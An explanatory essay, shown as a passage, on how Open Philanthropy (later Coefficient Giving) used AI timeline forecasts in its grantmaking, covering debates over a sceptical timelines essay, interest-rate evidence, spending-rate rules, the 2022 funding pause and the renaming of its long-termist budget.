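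The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano objected that most of the steps were not necessary for AGI, a problem that using conditional probabilities does not fix. He thought a war over Taiwan would delay AGI without making it impossible, and that unusually good algorithms could make up for scarce chips or clumsy robots. Multiplying the steps' probabilities gives the chance that everything goes right, but AGI could arrive by 2043 even if several things went wrong. He compared the method to estimating the chance that five random numbers have an above-average sum by calculating the chance that all five are above average, which gives 1 in 32 instead of the correct 1 in 2.

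He also thought some of the numbers were too low, especially the 16 per cent for running costs. He read the essay as putting the useful work of a brain at 10²⁰ to 10²¹ operations a second, at least a hundred thousand times what Carlsmith thought would probably be enough. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders replied that he had wrongly attributed several beliefs to them, including that AI would have to simulate neurons precisely.

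Self-driving cars were one of their main examples. Companies had spent billions, and the cars still learned to drive more slowly than teenagers, because simulations are imperfect and real driving is a slow and expensive way to collect data. Christiano answered that the essay already listed weak algorithms and too little computation as obstacles, and either could explain the slow progress, so the cars were poor evidence for a third. In 2017 he had himself expected people to be able to hail a driverless taxi in 10 to 20 American cities by mid-2023, but they could do so in one at most. Waymo now sells driverless rides in several cities, which weakens the sceptics' example.

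Both sides agreed that their biggest disagreement was about how much AI would speed up its own development, and events have favoured Christiano on that point. According to 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines*, a spell of scepticism in 2025 was followed in early 2026 by many experts suddenly predicting an imminent intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves AI. Efficiency has also grown quickly. The essay required the cost of computation to fall by at least five orders of magnitude. If running costs fell threefold a year, as training costs have, better software alone would achieve that in ten and a half years, before the end of 2033.

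Robotics is the strongest remaining part of the sceptical case. AI that could do nearly all valuable tasks would have to do physical ones, and one of the two entrants could not see how an AI would practise teaching real children to swim. Even so, an estimate below 1 per cent now looks much too low, because AI that automates research could also work on robotics.

### What interest rates might reveal

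The winning entry on timing avoided technical forecasts altogether. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *AGI and the EMH*, tried to infer investors' beliefs from long-term interest rates. EMH stands for the efficient market hypothesis, the idea that prices already reflect all public information. Their starting point was a standard equation for the real interest rate, meaning the rate after inflation:

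r = ρ + σg

Here g is the expected growth rate, ρ is how heavily people discount the future, partly because they may not live to see it, and σ is how much they care about keeping their spending steady over time. With ρ at 1 per cent and σ at 1, growth of 2 per cent a year gives a real rate of 3 per cent, and growth of 30 per cent gives a real rate of 31 per cent. People who expect to be rich soon, or to die soon, have little reason to save, so borrowers must offer them more. The prospect of dangerous AI would therefore raise rates, as the prospect of rapid growth would.

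Since the arrival date is uncertain, the three economists used yearly probabilities based on Cotra's 2022 forecast: 2 per cent until 2030, 3 per cent until 2036 and 4 per cent after that. Over 30 years, these give about a 63 per cent chance of transformative AI. If a lender would get almost no benefit from being repaid in that case, the loan has value only in the other 37 per cent of cases, so the lender needs a little over 3 extra percentage points of interest a year to compensate. Their full calculation gave almost the same increase, with a 30-year real interest rate of 5.9 per cent instead of 2.8 per cent.

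| Belief about transformative AI | Increase in the 30-year real rate |
|---|---|
| 10 per cent by 2043 | 0.5 points |
| 20 per cent by 2043 | 1.1 points |
| 45 per cent by 2043 | about 3 points |
| 50 per cent by 2032 | 6.5 points |
| 50 per cent by 2027 | 13 points |

The real interest rate in the United States was 1.6 per cent at the end of 2022, and no real rate in the data for "AGI and the EMH" had ever passed 5 per cent. The paper concluded that either transformative AI was probably decades away or markets were badly wrong. A philanthropist who believed markets were wrong should borrow cheaply and spend the money now, which was one answer to Open Philanthropy's question about how fast to give.

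The first and third rows happen to match the ends of the judges' range. By this method, a 45 per cent estimate was clearly inconsistent with bond prices, but a 10 per cent estimate implied an effect of only half a percentage point. The same rate had risen by two points during 2022, which Chow and colleagues attributed mainly to inflation, the war in Ukraine and tighter monetary policy. Interest rates could therefore provide evidence against very short timelines, but could hardly be used to distinguish a 10 per cent chance from none.

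Jakob (2023), in *No, the EMH does not imply that markets have long AGI timelines*, replied that well-informed investors have no way to get rich from such a bet. By the time it pays off, they will be either dead or so wealthy that the money hardly matters. They would therefore spend a bit more now, but no individual can spend enough to move world interest rates. On this view, rates reflect what tens of millions of ordinary savers expect and little of what the best-informed investors believe. The reply is strongest if AI arrives with no warning. If other people notice in time, rates could rise while money still matters, and an early bet would be profitable. Sanders thought it was too strong to call the original argument refuted, since people with a great deal of money at stake were still betting against AGI.

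Later research raises a more basic problem, that good news about AI may push interest rates down. Andrews and Farboodi (2026), in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, studied 30 releases of major AI models between November 2022 and December 2025. Yields on long-term American government bonds fell around the releases, by more than a tenth of a percentage point at some maturities, and stayed lower for about six weeks. The falls were concentrated around releases after which forecasters on the website Metaculus expected AGI sooner. So investors seem to respond to AI progress, but in the opposite direction from what the contest entry implies.

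Economists have offered several explanations for why interest rates could be low even if investors expect AI to speed up growth. Howard Kung, James Paron and a co-author argue in *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI* (2026) that faster growth raises tax revenue far more than it raises government spending, which makes government debt safer. In the model behind *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026), growth rises from 2 to 11 per cent while the safe interest rate falls to nearly zero. If either paper is right, low rates in 2022 were weak evidence of long timelines.

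Real rates have nevertheless risen. The ten-year rate was also 1.6 per cent at the end of 2022, and it was 2.92 per cent on 16 November 2026, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Real Treasury Yield Reaches 2.92%, Setting a Benchmark for Bitcoin* (2026). Anyone who followed the entry's advice to bet on higher rates has so far been right about the direction. AI may not be the reason, though. The summary of Mercatus Center's *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026), an interview recorded in March, still includes the question of why Silicon Valley's growth expectations were not yet showing up in interest rates.

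### Effect on views and grants

Although the contest's title included the word "worldviews", Open Philanthropy treated AI timelines as estimates. It asked for probabilities, gave most of the marks for changing them, and had health staff and long-termists judge the same arguments on one panel. Under the 2016 policy, it gave money to a worldview because argument might never settle the dispute, but in the contest it paid for arguments that might settle it.

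Open Philanthropy published the judges' estimates as a range, from 10 to 45 per cent, without an average. It ranked the essays against each other, so it would have paid out the full $225,000 even if no judge had changed their mind. The Future Fund, by contrast, had started from a single estimate, 20 per cent by 2043, and said in advance how far an entrant had to move it. When a reader asked about the results, Schukraft answered that he "wouldn't model Open Phil as having a single view on these sorts of questions". Someone setting a budget would still have had to choose a number from the range or do without one.

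Schukraft wrote that he would not interpret the winning entries as collectively moving the judges' views "a ton". He added that the winners were unsurprisingly more sceptical about AI risk than the judges, who had been looking for the best challenges to their own position. But an argument that AI would arrive sooner than the foundation expected would also have been a challenge, and none of the winners made one. The foundation's published forecasts turned out to be wrong in that direction.

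No known public document connects any entry to a change in a grant or a budget. The foundation recommended $6.3 million over three years for the Forecasting Research Institute's work, but did so in December 2022, three months before the contest opened.

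## The minimum standard for long-term grants, 2020 to 2024

When the Future Fund collapsed in November 2022, Open Philanthropy had to decide which long-term grants it could still afford. In theory, it already had a method from the "last dollar" project, which Cotra described in her 2021 interview with 80,000 Hours. The project was an attempt to work out how good a grant must be to be worth funding now instead of later.

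### How the last dollar sets the standard

A bucket with limited capital gives up some later grant whenever it makes one today. If it always prefers its better options, it gives up the least valuable grant it would ever have made, its "last dollar." Cotra's rule is therefore that each year the bucket should fund everything that beats the last dollar and save the rest of its money. To apply the rule, a funder has to estimate how much good the last dollar will do and how many better projects will turn up each year.

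Suppose, with invented numbers, that a long-term bucket has $1,200 million. Every year until transformative AI arrives offers equally good projects, and money is useless afterwards. As with the earlier invented foundation, an extra dollar does half as much good when spending is twice as high. If we ignore interest, the best plan is to spend the same amount every year.

| Money | Years left | Yearly spending | Good done by the last dollar |
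|---|---|---|---|
| $1,200 million | 30 | $40 million | 1 |
| $600 million | 30 | $20 million | 2 |
| $1,200 million | 15 | $80 million | 0.5 |
| $600 million | 15 | $40 million | 1 |

The standard that a grant has to meet doubles if the bucket loses half its money, but halves if the funder has half as long to spend it, because the money has to be spent faster. A funder that lost money and shortened its AI timelines at the same time could therefore sensibly leave its standard unchanged.

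If a funder doubles its estimate of what every AI grant is worth, the value of the last AI grant it funds doubles too, and the ranking of AI projects stays the same. A higher estimate matters only when the funder compares AI with another cause, such as pandemics.

Funders may also have reason to wait. Cotra's colleagues on the near-termist side were building a model in which money grows and good opportunities decline at constant rates, which implies giving away a constant fraction each year. She expected the timing of long-term spending to depend instead on when the risks arise. She thought the best opportunities in AI would come roughly five or ten years before transformative AI. Before that period, funders know less about what will help and have fewer people to support. After it, other funders may be providing so much money that Open Philanthropy's adds little.

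Suppose that in the last ten years before transformative AI, an extra dollar does four times as much good as it would at the same level of spending in an earlier year. The hypothetical bucket should then spend $20 million this year if transformative AI is 30 years away, $24 million if it is 20 years away, and $120 million if it is ten years away. Moving the forecast from 30 years to 20 raises this year's spending by only a fifth, while moving it from 20 to ten multiplies it by five.

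### A pandemic programme as the benchmark

The field of AI safety was so small in 2020 that Open Philanthropy did not know whether its long-term bucket could spend a very large sum well. This affected the division between buckets, since the case for doubling a bucket's budget is weak if the extra money would do no good. Near-termists could fund GiveDirectly, a charity that gives cash to extremely poor people. It could absorb more than Open Philanthropy could ever give, and each dollar would do about 100 times as much good as a dollar given to an average American, because the recipients are about 100 times poorer. Cotra looked for a "GiveDirectly of longtermism", a way to help the long-term future that could also absorb very large sums.

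She chose pandemic preparedness because biotechnology is expensive and already employs many scientists whom a funder could recruit. AI safety work was mostly thinking, few people did it, and it was unclear how to spend billions on it. Open Philanthropy had also looked at climate change and judged it substantially less promising than AI or pandemics by long-term standards.

The programme would shorten the time between the discovery of a new pathogen and the first vaccines or antiviral drugs from several months or a year to a month or a few weeks. It would pay for vaccines against whole families of viruses, stockpiles, equipment to sequence a virus where it first appears, and better ways to predict which molecules will bind to a virus.

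Cotra assumed that the world would eventually gain this ability anyway and that the money would only bring it forward. If the ability arrived in 2040 instead of 2041, the programme would remove some fraction of one year's existential risk from pandemics, meaning the risk that a pandemic kills everyone or permanently ruins humanity's prospects. She estimated the cost at roughly $200 trillion per world saved.

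The figure is a price per unit, and nobody proposed to spend that much. At that price, $10 billion lowers the chance of catastrophe by 1 in 20,000. To use invented inputs, a $10 billion programme would achieve this if it gained one year, the annual risk were 1 in 10,000, and the response removed half of that risk.

Cotra considered $200 trillion quite a good price because it was less than two years of world economic output. It is less impressive by near-termist standards, which count only people alive today. Divided among about 8 billion people, it comes to $25,000 per person, or about $600 per year of life if people have 40 years left on average. GiveWell estimated that bed nets cost about $100 per year of life, so they are still the better purchase by those standards.

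The estimate also depends on its figure for the annual risk of an existential pandemic, which nobody can measure. If the true risk is a tenth of that figure, the price rises to $2,000 trillion. AI timelines affect the estimate too, because a better vaccine system in 2040 is worth little if transformative AI arrives in 2035 and either makes it obsolete or causes the catastrophe itself. Cotra's median forecast was then in the 2050s, so this would have lowered the system's estimated value only modestly, but it would lower it a great deal under the forecasts common by 2026.

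Cotra meant the benchmark to be conservative. In practice Open Philanthropy would spread the bucket's money over several causes, and she thought AI work was then more cost-effective than the pandemic programme. The estimate did not change short-term spending, because Open Philanthropy was struggling to find enough good long-term grantees and did not need to limit its spending. She had started a second estimate, focused on AI and based on ten hypothetical projects that would each receive a tenth of the money. It was meant to be a best guess instead of a lower bound.

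### Why AI did not take all the long-term money

Cotra thought AI was probably a bigger problem than pandemics, but she expected the last dollar spent on AI to do less good than a dollar spent on pandemics. Both causes fall under the long-termist worldview, so a funder can compare them directly.

Suppose the first $100 million spent on AI removes 30 units of risk, the second 15 and the third 7, while the first $100 million spent on pandemics removes 10. A funder with $300 million in one bucket should spend $200 million on AI and $100 million on pandemics. If news about timelines then doubles the value of all AI work, the third $100 million spent on AI would remove 14 units, more than the 10 from pandemic work, so the pandemic money should go to AI instead. Pandemic work has no protected share under this rule, and would keep its money only if nobody could find a third AI project worth funding,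 which was a realistic possibility in 2021.

The month the interview came out, a reader asked Cotra in her online question-and-answer session whether Open Philanthropy also divided money within each worldview, for example between short and long AI timelines. She answered that it had no firm divisions beyond the three worldviews. This is the clearest statement from the period that people with short timelines had no budget of their own.

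GiveWell's researchers each recorded their answers to hard questions in a spreadsheet, and GiveWell usually reported the median. Cotra told 80,000 Hours that she wished Open Philanthropy had the capacity to do the same. Only three or four of its staff had thought much about AI timelines, two of them deeply, and two or three worked on pandemics, one of them in depth. Colleagues deferred to one another across causes more than she thought ideal, so the choice between AI and pandemics depended on the judgement of a few specialists.

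When asked in the reader session how she would spend an imaginary $10 billion, Cotra replied that there were not $10 billion worth of projects she would be excited to support. She expected more and better projects in the medium term, so she thought the next dollar was worth saving.

### The pause of November 2022

According to Berger, Open Philanthropy's available assets fell by roughly half during 2022, largely because the share price of Meta, the company that owns Facebook, had dropped. By March 2024 they had recovered about half of the loss. FTX's Future Fund had quickly become a major supporter of work on AI and pandemics. When it collapsed, many of its grantees needed another funder.

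That November Karnofsky announced a pause on most new long-term commitments. It covered AI, pandemics and efforts to expand effective altruism, a movement of people trying to do the most good they can. Karnofsky (2023) repeated the reasons in *We're no longer "pausing most new longtermist funding commitments"*: Open Philanthropy had to consider projects that FTX would have funded, its own capital had shrunk, and the field was growing along with its rate of spending. Open Philanthropy still made some grants during the pause, mostly urgent ones that seemed very likely to meet a higher standard.

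None of these reasons concerned when transformative AI would arrive. The pause also could not have been a reaction to ChatGPT, because it began before OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November.

Former Future Fund grantees could apply for help if they worked in Open Philanthropy's long-term areas. In *Open Phil is seeking applications from grantees impacted by recent events*, Open Philanthropy promised to judge them by the same standard as other applicants and warned that this standard would probably rise. The pause lasted until about the end of December, and Karnofsky reported its end on 30 January 2023.

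### A standard made from past grants

To set the new standard, staff ranked nearly all the long-term grants Open Philanthropy had made in the previous 18 months, along with some made by funders linked to FTX. They put one grant above another if they would choose it when they could make only one of the two. Team leaders ranked their own teams' grants, and Karnofsky merged the lists, mostly keeping the leaders' judgements. Sometimes they ranked parts of a grant separately, since a project's first $1 million might do much more than its second.

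They then estimated how much they could spend each year if the money had to last 20 to 50 years. They assumed that long-term work would eventually receive 30 to 50 per cent of all Open Philanthropy's funds; by the end of 2022 it had received about 30 per cent. With investments growing by 5 per cent a year after inflation, the possible rates look like this:

| Years the money lasts | Share of starting capital spent each year |
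|---|---|
| 10 | about 13% |
| 20 | about 8% |
| 50 | about 5.5% |
| Forever | just under 5% |

Karnofsky gave figures for 20 years and longer, and the same arithmetic gives the figure for ten years. He was right that it makes little difference whether the money has to last 20 years or 50. But spending it in ten years requires a rate more than 50% higher than the 20-year rate.

Staff divided the ranked grants into tiers and looked at the cost of funding everything down to each tier. They agreed, with "a heavy dose of intuition", to fund projects at least as good as the weakest grants in tier 4. They would fund tier 5 under some conditions, such as when a grant needed little investigation. About 40 per cent of the previous 18 months' spending would have qualified with the cutoff at tier 4, and about 70 per cent with tier 5 included. Karnofsky's central estimate of the share that would have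 qualified was 55 per cent.

These are percentages of dollars, and a few large grants dominate them. Haydn Belfield, commenting on Karnofsky's post, counted 142 long-term grants worth about $235 million. The ten largest made up more than half of that, including $38.9 million for a think tank, about a sixth of the total. So the share of projects that would have lost funding could be quite different from 45 per cent.

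One grant that fell below the new standard had helped to buy Wytham Abbey, a conference venue near Oxford. Open Philanthropy later asked the owner to sell it. Berger said the proposal had come when FTX was making huge commitments and money seemed plentiful. The grant now looked too weak, but he did not see this as a big problem, because he thought a funder whose grants all still look good after its expected funding halves must have been too cautious before. He did regret not objecting at the time, because critics later made the building a symbol of hypocrisy.

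Karnofsky accepted that the last-dollar method would be better in principle. He had seen and made several attempts to estimate the necessary numbers, but none produced recommendations he believed or understood well enough to follow. He therefore started from a reasonable rate of spending and derived the standard from it. Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, asked whether the weakest grants were now two or three times as good as before. Karnofsky had no good answer, and said this difficulty was much of the reason for using a ranking.

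AI and pandemic grants were ranked in one list, as Cotra's argument about diminishing returns implies they should be. Views on AI timelines could affect a grant's rank, but nobody had to state a date. Karnofsky noted that the order could also depend on what each ranker expected of future opportunities, though he doubted that differences in these expectations had mattered much. Some readers asked him to publish the tiers, as global health funders often do with their standards. Without the published tiers, outsiders can't tell whether AI grants did better than pandemic grants under the new standard.

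### Money, AI progress and staff

While Karnofsky was resetting the standard, Open Philanthropy began a wider review of how to divide Good Ventures' money between long-term work and global health and wellbeing. Berger reported the result in March 2024. Open Philanthropy would keep the higher standard but try to roughly double its spending on global catastrophic risks over the next few years, if it found enough projects that met that standard.

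The loss of FTX's money was a reason for both decisions. Open Philanthropy had expected the Future Fund to give away tens of billions of dollars, a forecast Berger called "very wrong, in hindsight". Its collapse cut the expected future funding for the field by more than half. As in the example of the invented bucket, Open Philanthropy assumes by default that an extra dollar does twice as much good when total spending is half as high. So it could be more selective about each long-term grant, and it also had a stronger case for increasing the long-term budget.

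Berger thought Open Philanthropy's own losses also favoured the long-term bucket. He thought most health projects were close to the minimum standard, so a small rise would exclude many of them, while long-term projects ranged from far above it to far below. Karnofsky's ranking suggests a smaller contrast, because if the long-term standard had roughly doubled, nearly half the dollars in that bucket had gone to work less than twice as good as the old minimum.

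Progress in AI was a separate reason for the planned expansion. AI risk was attracting far more attention, but other philanthropists still gave little money to it. Governments were more willing to act, as new legislation and the AI safety institutes in the United States, Britain and Japan showed. Berger's own growing concern about AI was another factor. He did not say how much of the increase was due to AI and how much to FTX, so it is unclear from the plan how strongly a change in timelines affected the budget.

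Open Philanthropy's smaller decision in 2023 to invite proposals for tests of AI agents and for research on the effects of language models is easier to explain. Berger said the purpose was to understand the many new AI systems that companies had released that year.

The decision to expand had little effect on grants in 2023, which Berger attributed to staffing. Spending on catastrophic risks had grown more than sevenfold between 2019 and 2022, while the number of programme staff had only doubled, so each employee was handling over three times as much money. He admitted that Open Philanthropy had hired too slowly to take advantage of the new opportunities.

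In October 2023 Cotra and five colleagues answered questions about a hiring round for more than 20 posts. By then she was leading the grants for technical AI safety (research on how to make AI systems behave safely). She wrote that this giving was "far away from where it should be" (Cotra 2023, *New roles on my team*). She estimated that it was about $25 million in 2022 and a similar amount so far in 2023, and thought it could readily double or more with more people to assess grants and run the programme.

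### Criticism of slow spending on AI

Critics had questioned the pace of spending as soon as Karnofsky announced the new standard. In the comments on his post, Bogdan Ionut Cirstea asked why the money should last 20 to 50 years when many people's timelines had become much shorter. He suggested planning for scenarios in which Open Philanthropy spent at least its AI money within five to ten years. He said he knew of no change to its spending plans, even after Cotra published her shorter timelines. Robi Rahman added that it made no sense to spread research grants over 50 years if human-level AI would arrive in 20.

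Karnofsky replied in March 2023 that even a funder with a median timeline well under 20 years might want to save money for a "crunch time" close to transformative AI, when it would be much clearer what to do. He added that a 10 to 25 per cent chance of longer timelines was some reason not to spend everything quickly. He would have accepted faster spending if the projects just below the standard had been strong enough, but after looking through the ranking he did not think they were. Tristan Cook, who had built models of the best spending schedule, agreed that in these models it could be best to keep a large reserve for such a period.

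How much this justifies depends on the forecast. In the invented example of a $1,200 million bucket with equally good years, someone certain that transformative AI is ten years away should spend $120 million a year. Someone who sees a 20 per cent chance that it is 30 years away instead should spend about $86 million a year for the first ten years and keep the remaining 29 per cent for the other 20. A modest chance of long timelines is therefore a good reason to keep a reserve, but not to spend as if long timelines were likely.

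Open Philanthropy's new standard implied a slow pace of spending. Karnofsky wrote that spending could roughly double before it reached a rate that would use up the money in 20 years, so it was starting at about 4 per cent of capital a year. If returns were 5 per cent, the money would never run out at that rate, although he expected spending to grow.

Even so, a rate of 4 per cent was reasonable if Cotra's forecast was right. If giving opportunities are equally good each year, the best plan spends money in proportion to the chance that transformative AI has not yet arrived. Her 2022 forecast put that chance at 85 per cent in 2030, 50 per cent in 2040 and 40 per cent in 2050. If the chance keeps falling by one percentage point a year after 2050, and the money has to last at most 50 years, the bucket should spend about 4 per cent in the first year. Someone who thought transformative AI was probably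 less than ten years away would want a much higher rate. On this simple model, Open Philanthropy's pace was consistent with its own forecast, and the critics' case depended on transformative AI arriving sooner than forecast.

The model does not cover how well Open Philanthropy judged the available projects, and Open Philanthropy later admitted to a mistake in that judgment. Karnofsky had thought too few projects were good enough to justify a lower standard. Seven months after his reply, Cotra wrote that more staff would probably lead quickly to more and better grants. Some of the apparent shortage of projects may therefore have come from having too few people to find and assess them.

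Technical AI safety grants came to roughly $50 million in 2024, about twice the 2022 figure. In March 2025 Berger acknowledged that this was still "too slow" and that Open Philanthropy should have expanded the work earlier. He attributed the delay mainly to difficulty making senior hires, including a failed search for an outside expert to run the programme, and to disappointment with the results of earlier technical grants. He thought Open Philanthropy had then been slow to recognise that AI progress was making this research more productive, because more capable systems let researchers test predictions that had previously been theoretical. He said it had probably also been too slow to hire people to work on protecting AI systems from theft.

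Berger's admission supports the critics' conclusion more than their reasoning. They had argued that Open Philanthropy was running out of time, but the mistake he described was underestimating how much good the research could do. A funder could make that mistake even if it correctly forecast when transformative AI would arrive.

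## How the budget categories were redefined, 2021 to 2025

While critics and staff argued about the pace of spending, Open Philanthropy was also redefining its budget categories. In 2018 they were based on ethical and methodological positions. By the end of 2025 they were mostly based on subjects, such as catastrophic risk or scientific progress, and outside donors could choose among them. This matters for AI timelines because progress in AI is good evidence about which dangers are urgent, but no evidence for or against long-termist ethics.

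### Two sides with separate heads

In June 2021 Open Philanthropy made Berger co-chief executive and split its grantmaking in two. Karnofsky wrote in *Open Philanthropy's New Co-CEO* that he would keep the long-termist side, which covered AI, pandemics and efforts to recruit people to protect the long-run future. Berger would oversee grants for GiveWell's charities, scientific research, farm animal welfare and criminal justice reform, among other causes. Both men reported directly to the board.

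The 2018 rules had separated near-termists who counted only humans from those who also counted animals. Berger now oversaw both categories. Karnofsky kept the worldview research on AI and pandemics, so the staff who forecast transformative AI reported to the person whose budget their forecasts affected most.

Berger's side became "Global Health and Wellbeing". Karnofsky dropped the name "near-termist" because it wrongly suggested that the work didn't value future generations. He described the difference between the sides largely in terms of evidence. Berger's team gave more weight to track records and was more likely to see recognisable results within about ten years. The long-termist team worked on problems where evidence was thin, and some of its premises might not become clear for decades. Berger's team aimed to increase health and wellbeing worldwide, while the long-termist team aimed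 to raise the probability of a very long-lasting, positive future.

*Our Progress in 2022 and Plans For 2023* (Berger, May 2023) announced that Open Philanthropy would revisit the division of money "across worldviews" and expected to have a "house view" by the end of the year. Berger wrote that the main limit on long-termist spending had been the supply of good grants, so the boundary between the buckets had probably not held AI grants back much before 2022. The boundary mattered more once long-termist causes could absorb more money and the foundation's assets had shrunk.

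The co-CEO arrangement ended on 27 July 2023, when Karnofsky (2023) announced in *Alexander Berger is Now Sole CEO of Open Philanthropy* that he would work only on AI strategy. Oehlsen took over Global Health and Wellbeing. The following February, Berger (2024), in *Introducing Open Philanthropy’s New Leadership Team*, named Howie Lempel interim head of the other side of the organization, in a role parallel to Oehlsen's. In March 2025 Berger made Oehlsen president and added AI to her existing responsibilities for pandemics, science and global health research, so the division of management no longer matched the worldviews of 2018.

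### From "longtermism" to "global catastrophic risks"

Berger's May 2023 review still referred to a "Longtermism portfolio". By 26 September, Open Philanthropy was advertising jobs on its "Global Catastrophic Risks Team", according to its *Blog Posts*, so it probably changed the name that summer. It also renamed its "Effective Altruism Community Growth (Longtermism)" team "Global Catastrophic Risks Capacity Building".

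"Longtermism" names an ethical view, while a global catastrophic risk is a danger that people can want to reduce for different reasons. Someone who cares only about people alive today has little reason to prevent a disaster in 2100 but a strong reason to prevent one in 2032. Open Philanthropy noted in 2018 that a large enough reduction in catastrophic risk could be worth funding for the current generation's sake alone.

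How much a programme must lower the probability of an AI catastrophe to meet the health side's standard depends on when the catastrophe would happen. By 2024, according to Berger, the minimum standard was roughly one extra year of healthy life for every $50. Suppose, to keep the arithmetic simple, that all 8 billion people alive today have 40 healthy years left and that an AI catastrophe would kill everyone. If it came in five years, each person would lose 35 years, for a total of 280 billion years, worth $14 trillion at $50 each. A $1 billion programme would then meet the health standard if it lowered the probability of the catastrophe by 1 in 14,000.

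| Catastrophe would come in | Years lost per person | Cut in risk needed from $1 billion |
|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 35 | 1 in 14,000 |
| 20 years | 20 | 1 in 8,000 |
| 30 years | 10 | 1 in 4,000 |
| 40 years or more | 0 | No cut is enough |

For a long-termist, the loss is about the same in every row, because nearly all of it falls on later generations. The loss is larger at earlier dates for someone who counts only people alive now, though counting people born in the meantime would make the difference smaller. Short timelines can therefore give people who reject long-termist ethics a reason to support AI work.

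But they don't guarantee it. Cotra's cautious estimate for pandemic preparedness is $200 trillion per world saved, which implies that spending $1 billion lowers the risk by 1 in 200,000. AI work would have to be at least 14 times as effective to pass the test in the top row.

### Who gave this reason

Open Philanthropy explained the new name in a footnote to its March 2024 review. It thought the name better reflected its view that AI and biological risks were not only long-term issues, because both "could threaten the lives of many people in the near future". The footnote contains no date and does not mention a changed forecast. Open Philanthropy also did not claim there that AI grants could meet the health side's standard.

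In November 2023, Barnes (2023) guessed in *Tom Barnes's Quick takes* that several organisations were dropping the word "longtermism" almost entirely for public relations reasons. Claire Zabel, who led Open Philanthropy's capacity-building team, replied that this was not her main motive. "Further updates towards shorter AI timelines moved me substantially", she wrote, towards preferring the new term. She said that many people doing outreach mainly wanted others to work on AI or other catastrophic risks, and that shorter timelines made this more common, so the new term described their aims better.

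Zabel (2023) had argued for this kind of outreach that June in *EA and Longtermism*, a memo she first wrote in July 2022. The early draft is some evidence against Barnes's guess because it predates both the collapse of FTX and the release of ChatGPT. But she had marked the memo as her own hypothesis, not an official position, and her later comment about timelines was about wording rather than the size of a budget.

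Other people made the ethical part of the argument more fully. A researcher at Giving What We Can, which encourages people to donate to effective charities, told Barnes that the organization had made a similar change because its donors had different reasons for giving. Some want to protect future generations, while others think a catastrophe in the next few decades is likely and preventable enough that reducing the risk is the best way to help people alive now. A technical AI safety researcher objected to the talk of public relations, saying "I am not a longtermist". The essay *Talking about longtermism isn’t very important* argues that people can make existential risk a top priority without accepting longtermism. A commenter on *We should say more than x-risk is high* called longtermism "bad marketing" for a cause that mattered without it.

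There is no good evidence that Open Philanthropy renamed the budget because its AI timelines had shortened. Some people were arguing that AI work no longer needed long-termist ethics, though, and the foundation had accepted a version of that claim in principle since 2018.

Barnes asked why anyone who wants to help people alive today would still give to global health or animal charities if AI work is the best way to do that. Donors would no longer be choosing between worldviews, only between more and less cost-effective grants. This is a serious question for Open Philanthropy because it kept the two budgets separate, even though budgets with the same goal ought to compete for the same money.

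Open Philanthropy could answer that the two sides still disagreed about evidence. Ian David Moss, of the Effective Institutions Project, told Barnes that global health comes out ahead among causes with a highly developed evidence base, but that many other projects look competitive once a donor stops insisting on a well-proven minimum of impact. His group's rough estimates favoured preventing catastrophes even when it counted only the next ten years, though it had not compared that work with animal welfare. Distrust of such estimates is a dispute about method, which Open Philanthropy had always included in its definition of a worldview. That dispute can justify separate budgets for AI and health, but not for two people who both trust forecasts and disagree about when advanced AI will arrive.

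The new label also hid a disagreement within the catastrophic-risk budget. Barnes compared a disaster that kills 99 per cent of people with one that kills everyone. The second is only about 1 per cent worse if you count present lives, but a long-termist could consider it incomparably worse if the survivors of the first would have recovered. Grantmakers using these two standards would rank some projects very differently, and the footnote doesn't state which they would use.

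In October 2025 the AI programme changed its name from "Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence" to "Navigating Transformative AI". The new name implies that a transition is coming, but not when. Open Philanthropy's *AI Program Update* (2025) attributed the change to a misconception that the organisation opposed AI or technology in general, and to an interest in securing AI's benefits as well as preventing disasters. The vast majority of the work the programme funded was still aimed at catastrophic risk, and it was not changing how it chose grants.

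### The 2025 restatement of worldview diversification

A month later, the organisation became Coefficient Giving and relaunched its website. *The Story Behind Our New Name* (2025) says it still divided resources between worldviews. But the new site's shorter account of the policy, also called *Worldview Diversification*, differs from the 2018 update in several ways.

| | 2018 update | 2025 restatement |
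|---|---|---|
| Worldviews | Long-termist; near-termist and human-centric; near-termist and animal-inclusive | Global Health and Wellbeing; Global Catastrophic Risk; Scientific and Technological Progress; Animal-Inclusive |
| Science funding | A practical bucket of at least $50 million a year | A worldview |
| Moral views with no common scale | One of several problems, of unclear extent | The most compelling reason to diversify |
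| Basis for shares | Credence, value at stake, fairness agreements and practical needs | Mainly how credible or well supported each worldview seems |
| Expected shares | At least 50 per cent long-termist, about 10 per cent "straightforward charity" | None given |
| AI timing | An example of why long-termists might deserve more | Absent |

The central idea in the new version is that some values are incommensurable, meaning they can't be compared on a common scale. Coefficient Giving argued that a worldview built on reciprocity between living people and one that adds up welfare over millions of years differ in what kind of thing they value, not just in how much. It acknowledged that this position is controversial in philosophy. It also kept the older argument from diminishing returns, which gives a reason to diversify even if a common scale exists.

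Coefficient Giving wrote that worldviews also involve "different empirical beliefs", which could include beliefs about AI timelines. The earlier definition already included uncertainty about facts. None of the four worldviews is defined by a timeline, and people with very different timelines could hold any of them. For example, someone who expects transformative AI in 2028 and someone who expects it in 2060 can both hold the Global Catastrophic Risk worldview. The value of the science worldview also depends on when transformative AI arrives, because AI might soon do much of the research that its grants support.

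The disappearance of fairness agreements matters more for AI. In 2018 they were the explicit way to move money from one worldview to another after surprising news about AI. Under the restatement, such news changes the shares only if it makes the catastrophic-risk worldview more "credible or well-supported". An AI forecast of 2030 instead of 2050 should not change the shares if that phrase refers only to moral plausibility, but it could change them a great deal if the phrase also covers facts about how near the danger is. Coefficient Giving did not specify which it meant and wrote that it had no precise formula.

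### Objections to the restatement

The clearest problem is Coefficient Giving's claim, made after an example comparing farm animals with global health, that moral assumptions almost wholly decide which causes come out on top, in effect "not new empirical data". This is true of the example, where the result depends on whether animals count, but not of AI and health. In the earlier choice between malaria nets and an AI grant, the ranking reversed at a credence of 8 per cent with no change in values. If the claim is meant generally, the foundation's own history also contradicts it. Berger's 2024 reasons for shifting towards catastrophic risks were the fall in assets, the loss of FTX's money and progress in AI, none of which is a moral discovery.

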